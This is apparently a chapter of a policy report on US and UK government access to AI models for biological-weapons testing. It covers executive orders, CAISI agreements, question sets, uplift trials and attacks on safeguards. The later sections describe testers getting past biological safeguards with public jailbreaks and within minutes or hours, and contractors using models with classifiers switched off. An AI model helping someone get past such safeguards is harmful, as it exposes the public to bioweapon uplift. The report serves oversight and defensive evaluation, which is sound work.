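Lists of known agents transfer even less well. The US select agent list has 63 entries, according to CSIS. It expects list-based screening to miss future AI-generated sequences that match none of them. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024), a National Academies study that the Department of Defense commissioned in 2016 had already recommended looking for better strategies than agent lists and access controls. The study offered a framework for assessing how usable a technology is, how usable it would be as a weapon, what an actor would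 need, and what could reduce the harm.

Lists remain in use because they are clear enough for a company to program into its software and for a court to tell whether someone broke the rule. Wheeler argues in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* that AI-designed sequences challenge any method that depends on resemblance to past hazards, which pushes regulators towards judging a sequence by what it does. The 2024 US framework moved in that direction by covering only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. But another National Academies study, in 2010, found it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Prediction is still so unreliable that the Paraphrase team could not say how many of its variants would work.

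The difficulty is greater with AI models. An agency can't provide a list of forbidden models as it might for viruses, because a model has no sequence to compare and its developer may not know everything it can do. Someone has to test each model, which requires access to it.

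## Mandates and agreements that give agencies access to models

No general US law entitles a security agency to inspect an AI model before its release. Since 2023, agencies have relied on presidential orders and memoranda, which the next president can cancel, and on voluntary agreements with a few companies. President Biden's documents gave biology a prominent place, but the public texts of the two that President Trump signed in June 2026 don't mention it. CAISI, the civilian testing institute, still tests for biological risks.

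| Date | Instrument | Provision for testing biological AI | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Companies report on very large models, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological sequences | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | The civilian institute leads voluntary tests; the Energy Department starts a pilot for classified ones | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
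| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | CAISI leads evaluations, with help from agencies that know biology | Still policy, but not law |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | None; early access depends on a model's cyber capability | In force |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | None in the public text | In force |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies set up their own controls and hire auditors; biological security appears in the December follow-up | Voluntary |

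### A threshold for biological models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents make demands on industry, to require companies to tell the government about the largest models they were training. The companies had to report how they protected the weights and the results of their own red-teaming, including whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

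Companies had to report a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The general threshold was 10^26, probably more than any model had needed by then. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which made sense because specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots.

Evo 2, a genome model released in February 2025, shows why the lower threshold for biological models mattered. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, calls it the largest specialised biological model and puts its training at 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which is 22.5 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one.

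The threshold was still crude, because it was based on how much computing a developer had used, regardless of whether the training data included dangerous viruses. AlphaFold 2 fell well below it by most estimates, as did most other specialised tools. A model trained on a mixture of text and biological sequences might have counted as general-purpose and been subject only to the higher threshold. The order also referred to "companies", so it was unclear whether university laboratories had to report. An agency would have learned from a report that a model existed and what its developer had found, but would have had no right to run the model and test it.

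Biden also directed the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could contribute to biological and other threats, and the Pentagon to commission the study that became the National Academies' 2025 report.

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the month before Evo 2 came out.

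### What the 2024 memorandum assigned

National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, was the fullest attempt to divide the testing among agencies. It required the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, to build a standing capacity for classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear risks. For chemical and biological risks, it provided only for the roadmap, the Energy Department's pilot project and the civilian institute's voluntary tests. A likely reason is that the cyber and nuclear fields each already had an agency in charge, whereas expertise in biological weapons was scattered.

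Under the memorandum, the civilian institute would respond to an alarming result by passing the findings to the developer and recommending ways to reduce the risk. The developer did not have to follow the recommendations.

The deadlines for the roadmap and the pilot fell in the spring of 2025, after the change of president. On 23 January, Trump had told officials to terminate his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The memorandum stayed formally in force for another 16 months, but it is unclear how far either project got.

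One lasting product of this period was the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the civilian institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. Its first members came from the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The initial list did not include the FBI or the CIA, and the memorandum had not assigned either agency a biological task by name.

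### CAISI's mandate

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He made it the companies' main government contact for testing and told it to focus on demonstrable national-security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. This role was close to the one Biden's memorandum had already given the institute, apart from the new name and a less cautious tone.

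In July, the White House released the AI Action Plan, which put CAISI in charge of evaluating leading models for national-security risks, working with developers and with agencies that had expertise in biology. CAISI was also to build and maintain evaluations with security agencies and research institutions, and federal agencies were to recruit AI researchers to do the work.

Hopkins welcomed these provisions but worried that CAISI would try to evaluate too many risks. Dozens of evaluations covering every conceivable biological danger would cost a lot and might draw attention to minor dangers. She recommended starting with pandemic-level outcomes, working back to the capabilities that could lead to them, and writing tests only for those capabilities. She also wanted agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology, since the plan mentioned only AI researchers.

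An action plan can set priorities for agencies, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it provides no money.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump returned to the subject because of computer security. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved very good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

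Section 2 covers the defense of government networks and critical infrastructure, partly through a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury. Section 3 covers access to models.

Clause 3(a) requires agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its model's results.

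Clause 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, and can help the government choose those partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure.

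Clause 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or pre-release approval.

Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier. The only substantive change, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, was a late concession that shortened the access period from 90 days to 30. That is long enough for question sets and some red-teaming, but probably too short for a laboratory trial of uplift like the one with 153 people, so a 90-day period would have mattered more for biology than for software.

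Some clauses of the order are less voluntary than others. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, and quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who said that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA can test a released model without its developer's help, but it would usually need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one, so in practice mainly the label is compulsory.

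Because the threshold measures only cyber capability, it would never cover a specialised model that could design dangerous proteins but could not hack. The government would get early access to a general-purpose model that crossed the threshold, and biologists might then examine it, unless the conditions on use prevented them.

Outsiders can't check whether the framework fills this gap. The White House discussed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. It planned to disclose the details only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it in September.

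### The national security memorandum of June 2026

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and one clause covers ending contracts with uncooperative suppliers. Two other clauses concern access to models.

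Clause 3(f) rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This removed the presidential basis for the roadmap and pilot on classified biological testing, and the public text does not replace them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns biological testing, which seems to have been dropped with the rest of the memorandum.

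Clause 4(c) orders the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff, all of which would be useful against biological misuse. But the stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft, including "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. An agency could probably use such a partnership to discuss bioweapons with a company, though nothing requires it to.

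The memorandum's list of addressees includes the FBI and the CIA but omits the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The health department is missing too.

The memorandum set two main deadlines. By 3 September, 90 days after signature, officials had to deliver a classified annex and a plan for secure computing, including a test range for AI. By 3 October, they had to deliver the company partnerships, a joint strategy on AI risk and standard methods for testing AI in national security. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Work finished on time might not be public, because the annex would be secret and White House officials review the testing methods before any publication. The annex might also contain a new biological assignment.

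The only public parts of the biological mandate that remain are the Action Plan, Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, and CAISI's agreements with companies. None of them requires a security agency to take part.

Biology has since reappeared on the agenda of a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in the autumn under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The White House released few details, but UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and Politico that the charter lists biosafety among its subjects. The force has 120 days to report to the president. Its job is to make recommendations, and the published accounts don't mention any power to test models.

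### What a company agrees to

In practice, agencies get access to unreleased general-purpose models mainly through CAISI's agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of signatories to five. Meta was not among them.

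The contracts don't appear to be public, so this outline relies on official descriptions. Each agreement is between a company and CAISI, which acts for the rest of the government. CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the company. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not say how many of these evaluations dealt with biology.

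Developers often give agencies versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is perhaps the most valuable term of an access agreement for biological testing. A publicly released model should refuse a dangerous question, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered. They need the version with reduced or no safeguards to measure the model's capability, and the public version to check whether the safeguards work.

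Security agencies usually get access to models through CAISI. Evaluators from across government may join a test, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where a weapons scientist can ask questions based on secret knowledge without showing them to the company. Working through CAISI spares a developer from negotiating with half a dozen agencies, but it also makes those agencies dependent on a small civilian office for access.

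The outline is much vaguer about publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart nevertheless released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests of both models covered biology. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why.

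The tests can produce the kind of finding an audit needs, but the agreements let the company decide what to do about it. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in the public descriptions requires a company to delay a release, fix a weakness or explain why it hasn't. Companies do have reasons to respond, since none wants to be known for ignoring a government warning before an attack. But if the warning is confidential, that pressure works only after something has gone wrong.

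### The White House accord

Under the September accord, companies instead hire the people who check them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams to do so, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met officials on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company was to form its team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they were to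 have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the timetable for technical controls, also due by the end of December, is to cover critical areas including cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

These commitments do not give security agencies access to models. An auditor hired by a company is unlikely to know what intelligence services know about weapons programmes, and would report its findings to the company's board. The Associated Press reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if companies were building their own evaluation systems or hiring outsiders.

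The accord could still gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for firms that never signed. A company that skipped a biological audit it had promised might have trouble defending that decision in court.

### The British route

Britain also relies on developers' consent, because UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. The institute began as a government taskforce in 2023. That November, several leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit that governments should test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had yet to provide pre-release access. By the end of 2024, the institute was testing unreleased models alongside its American counterpart, under a partnership the two governments had signed that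 spring.

The original taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, ministers said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the risks of advanced AI and form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

OpenAI has described in unusual detail what this access can include. In September 2025 it said that UK AISI had been attacking its safeguards against biological misuse for several months. The testers received unpublished details of how the safeguards worked and versions of models without some protections. They submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some led to repairs. This account comes from the company being tested, but it is better evidence that findings lead to action than anything CAISI has published about biology.

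The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and has kept publishing reports, including one in December 2025 on trends in the models it had tested. Its weakness is that most of the companies are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the British government has few ways to press OpenAI or Anthropic if they lose interest in cooperating, and the US government could discourage them from sharing models at all.

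### Whom the arrangements miss

All these arrangements cover a small group of large companies. CAISI had agreements with five companies in May, and the accord has six signatories. Nobody has designed an access agreement for the academics who build most specialised biological models.

The gap is partly due to an unclear definition. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, and Microsoft has built protein-design models, so two of CAISI's signatories work on both kinds of biological AI. But the published description of the agreements refers to "frontier" models, and it's unclear whether a protein model counts. Hopkins argues that a very small number of specialised models pose risks on a par with the frontier ones and should qualify for CAISI's tests. She would choose them by their training data, generality, computing power and ability to work with other models, among other factors, and have CAISI approach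 the developers. CSIS has made a similar proposal. Both proposals would use the existing voluntary system, so they would require staff and time but no new law.

Agencies can evaluate open-weight models without an agreement once the weights are public, as CAISI did with several DeepSeek models in 2025. But testing is most useful before the weights are released, when the government depends entirely on the developer for access. Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, signed the accord, but its auditors would have to report before a release to make much difference, and none of the published deadlines is tied to a release.

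For academics, funding conditions may work better than access agreements. Hopkins suggests that CAISI identify biological datasets that could enable a pandemic, and that scientists agree to controlled access in return for federal grants or government-funded computing. These conditions would apply before a university group trained a model, which is also when Hanke and colleagues wanted a review. They would not cover laboratories that are privately funded or abroad.

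Biden's threshold had faults, but it was the only provision that selected models by the kind of data they were trained on, regardless of how well known the developer was. A new version could drop the word "companies" and add a test for the most dangerous data. It would still miss small models, but the government would at least learn that another model like Evo 2 was coming.

### Fragmentation, and the case for voluntary access

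By late 2026, a developer with a worrying biological result had several possible contacts, of which CAISI was the official one. The NSA judged cyber capability, and the Treasury shared responsibility for the early-access framework. The Departments of War and Energy had orders to form their own partnerships. Under the memorandum, agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". Clayton's force was studying the whole subject.

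In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). CAISI's recent history supports this criticism. It has had no permanent head for months, and in the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings on matters such as bioweapons, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

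Another objection is that too much power is concentrated in the NSA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on covered models, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Her proposal covers cyber tests, but it could be extended to biology without much difficulty, because Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have the same legal status and considerable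 expertise in biological weapons.

The government favors the voluntary approach partly for the sake of speed. In his order Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and his officials regard AI as a race with China. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck gave a legal argument in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, saying that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". On this view, agencies have to rely on companies' cooperation because no statute clearly lets them require it.

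The record gives some support to the government's voluntary approach. Companies that could have refused have handed over unreleased models with the safeguards off, and more than 40 evaluations have followed. A firm facing a regulator with the power to block its product might have been less forthcoming. But the approach works best with companies that want to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria are already too narrow for biological risks because they leave out biology.

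Cooperation may also be less voluntary than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that officials could use the early-access period to extract concessions, and in June the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. A company in that position has to guess the consequences of refusing. A statute could at least set out what the government may demand and what it must keep confidential. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton's force is considering a narrower legal duty requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. The force's report is due in early 2027.

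## Testing general-purpose models for help with biological weapons

The access agreements don't specify what testers should do with a model. Most biological test campaigns follow roughly the same steps. The testers choose a type of attacker and a type of harm, then work out which of the model's abilities would matter to that attacker. They give the model sets of questions, have experts probe it, and attack its safeguards. Sometimes they also run a trial to find out whether people do better with the model than without it. Finally, someone compares the results with a threshold and decides how much protection the model needs.

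AI companies do most of this work themselves or pay specialist organisations to do it. Security agencies could improve every step, but the public record shows them taking part in only a few.

### Choosing the attacker and the harm

Companies usually consider two types of attacker. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of a coding model, defines CB1 as the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 as the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-1 instead covers people with basic technical backgrounds who want a known weapon, and its CB-2 covers experts who want a novel one. A model that helped experts make a known pandemic virus, but not a new one, would cross Meta's CB2 threshold but not Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

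Anthropic has since reworded its second threshold to cover only a model that can substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one.

Suppose most recent plots involved a small group with one trained microbiologist. Neither a novice nor a team of experts would then represent the typical attacker, and the company would have no way of knowing. An intelligence agency could correct the mistake without revealing any plot by describing a composite attacker with a certain level of skill, a budget and a few months to work.

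### Working back to capabilities of concern

The testers next break the harm into stages, such as planning, obtaining materials, laboratory production and release. For each stage, they ask what would stop the chosen attacker and whether a model could remove that obstacle. If it could, they treat that ability as a capability of concern.

Public tests focus on laboratory work, probably because virologists wrote many of them and because questions about the later stages are too hazardous to publish. Real attackers may get stuck elsewhere. An agency that knows why the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk took so long to reproduce an agent made at another Soviet plant could tell testers whether a model would have shortened the delay.

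Testers often can't use the dangerous task itself, so they choose a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills. Meta's private tests, for example, cover workflows for harmful agents or for "intentional proxies of those agents". A test will overstate the danger of a model if the proxy is much easier than the real task, and understate it if the proxy is much harder. The company can't try both tasks to compare them, but some scientists at Porton Down and the US national laboratories have worked with the real agents and could say how close the proxy is.

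### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest and most common tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological-risk tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. The main advantage of question sets is that anyone can compare scores between companies and over time.

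The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test's troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The virologists' low average, 22.1%, suggests that the questions are obscure, and a virologist at work can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, so o3's score doesn't establish that it was a better virologist than nearly all of them. SecureBio also left explicitly hazardous material out of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, therefore treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. That developer used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need an image, and warned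 that the result doesn't apply to the full test. Scores that two companies report on the virology test may therefore be based on different questions.

SecureBio keeps several other tests private, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Keeping it private limits the information hazard and stops developers from training models on the answers. Two further tests cover agents. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI work, report in *2025 in Review* that agents could use protein-design tools effectively but were inconsistent over a design job with many steps. They acknowledge that nobody knows how better scores translate into real-world risk.

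Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but marking a written protocol takes an expert or a second model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the second-model approach at RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They concluded that judging its effectiveness would require a more rigorous study of its accuracy, and that marking schemes worked poorly for matters such as the order of steps.

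An agency could write questions based on classified knowledge and run them on its own computers. It could also correctly mark answers where the published literature is wrong or incomplete, whereas a developer's graders would probably make mistakes. But if the questions stay secret and the agency reports only that a model got 60%, the developer won't know which knowledge to remove or which requests to block.

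### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming for capability, an expert works with the model for hours, usually with its safeguards off, and judges whether its help would make a difference to a real project. The expert can follow up a promising answer or notice that a confident one is nonsense, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

The approach depends on a small number of people. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its leading models of 2026, could not replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Much of the evidence came from experts who had worked with the model. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The conclusion may well be right, but a single enthusiastic expert could have changed the balance of opinion.

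Few living scientists have worked on a weapons programme, and those who have often can't discuss it with a company. Defence laboratories can bring these scientists together and let them talk freely. The scientists are especially useful for judging whether a design is new, because one that looks new to an academic virologist may be one that a state tried and abandoned decades ago.

### Uplift trials

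Neither a high score nor an impressed expert measures uplift, which requires a comparison group without the model.

Anthropic ran an early trial of this kind around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Novices with the model did somewhat better at a weapons-related planning task than those without it, but even their best plans contained mistakes that would have caused failure. A few months later the company repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4. Participants with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Both trials were small and measured written plans.

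*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect, the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Chan and colleagues cited. Novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so even its lower end is a large gain. Scale AI, the data company behind the study, says novices with models beat trained experts on several tests.

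The models working alone often beat the novices using them. The novices evidently weren't getting the best out of the models, so the study probably understates what a more skilful user could do. This result also makes the comparison a little artificial, because an attacker could leave this type of task entirely to a model.

#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. In this trial, which Chan and colleagues also summarised, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts,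 in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was completion of three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus widely used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
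|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, 5.2% of the model group finished, compared with 6.6% of the comparison group, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. But only nine people finished across both groups, and two more in the model group would have made its completion rate slightly higher than the comparison group's.

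A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval for the uplift of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. The paper's interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be otherwise, or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. It is hard to reconcile with a very large effect, such as models enabling most novices to finish within eight weeks.

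The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial excludes a gain of that size, 21.6 percentage points, at least for people like the participants. It doesn't exclude the planned ratio of about 2.1, which is well inside the interval. The researchers calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. I estimate that a reliable test of whether models double the completion rate from 6.6% would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

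The other measures suggest modest help. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The pooled estimate in the last row of the table gives about an 85% chance that models helped. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The chat transcripts help explain the pattern. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got sequences and reagents wrong for the DNA assembly. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Sandbrink's expectation that assistants would do little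 to build muscle memory.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into distinct tasks and tested models that are now old. The trial also measured averages, but a security agency worries about the most capable people who might try, and five of these novices finished all three tasks without any AI.

#### OpenAI and Los Alamos

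In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, announced joint laboratory tests. They planned to examine how GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images, helped experts and novices with routine bench work. Los Alamos researchers later ran a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard exercise in modifying bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier bench studies, including this one, as very small or short. The pilot couldn't give a useful estimate of how much the AI model helped, but it gave Los Alamos some practice in running such trials.

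Agencies could contribute most by running larger trials with more realistic participants. A defence laboratory could recruit people who match the composite attacker, including some with a few years of training, and give them more than eight weeks. It could also test whether success at the proxy task predicts success at something closer to the real one, and keep the result classified.

### Attacking the safeguards

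Testers also try to get harmful help from a model with its safeguards on. In 2024, the US institute tested both the abilities and the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models. With access to biological software, the model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In most cases, the testers also got past the safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed for that purpose.

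Companies have since added classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous biology in a conversation and block it. CAISI and UK AISI have both tried to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic says their work "materially improved the security of our systems". UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That is a real improvement, but it wouldn't stop a determined group with the same skills.

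In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Most people who want such information have good reasons, so this isn't necessarily a failure. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a new test of refusals, argues that most existing tests fail to separate catastrophic risks from dual-use research and harmless knowledge. A model can score badly on such a test for answering questions that a biology student ought to be able to ask.

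Safeguards can also be missing altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for 11 months without the biological classifiers, in about 133 million chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in the review that followed, another Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

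Anthropic also conceded that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An infiltrator could therefore have hidden easily among the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Staff read 30 of these and found no bad ones, but a few dozen of the rest could still be bad.

No jailbreak test would have found this gap. A counter-intelligence officer on the test team, whose job involves thinking about infiltration, might have asked early on who could use the model without its filters.

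### The nuclear classifier as a model for biology

The most complete example of a security agency and an AI company working together concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude for nuclear and radiological risks in 2024. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's Frontier Red Team Evaluates AI Risks in Cybersecurity and Biosecurity* says that the testing took place in a classified environment and that the arrangement could serve as an example for other sensitive fields.

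In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with NNSA's help to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. NNSA experts listed signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones, at a level of classification that allowed them to share the list with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and to write hundreds of artificial conversations, so it didn't have to give the government any user's messages. In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it wrongly flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons.

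This arrangement solves the problem of a secret score that doesn't help the developer, because the company received a list it could build into its product while the NNSA kept the knowledge behind it. For biology, an agency could supply a similar list and withhold a second set of test conversations to check whether the finished classifier had learned the general pattern or only the examples.

Biology is harder. US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment it exists, and one agency is responsible for it. The equivalent biological knowledge is scattered among agencies, and much of it is published in journals. Far more people have legitimate reasons to ask about viruses than about warheads. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless conversations about biology. A biological list would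 therefore have to be narrower than the nuclear one to be much use, so the agencies would have to agree on the few things that matter most.

### From results to a finding

Companies rarely claim that a model has definitely crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop biological weapons.

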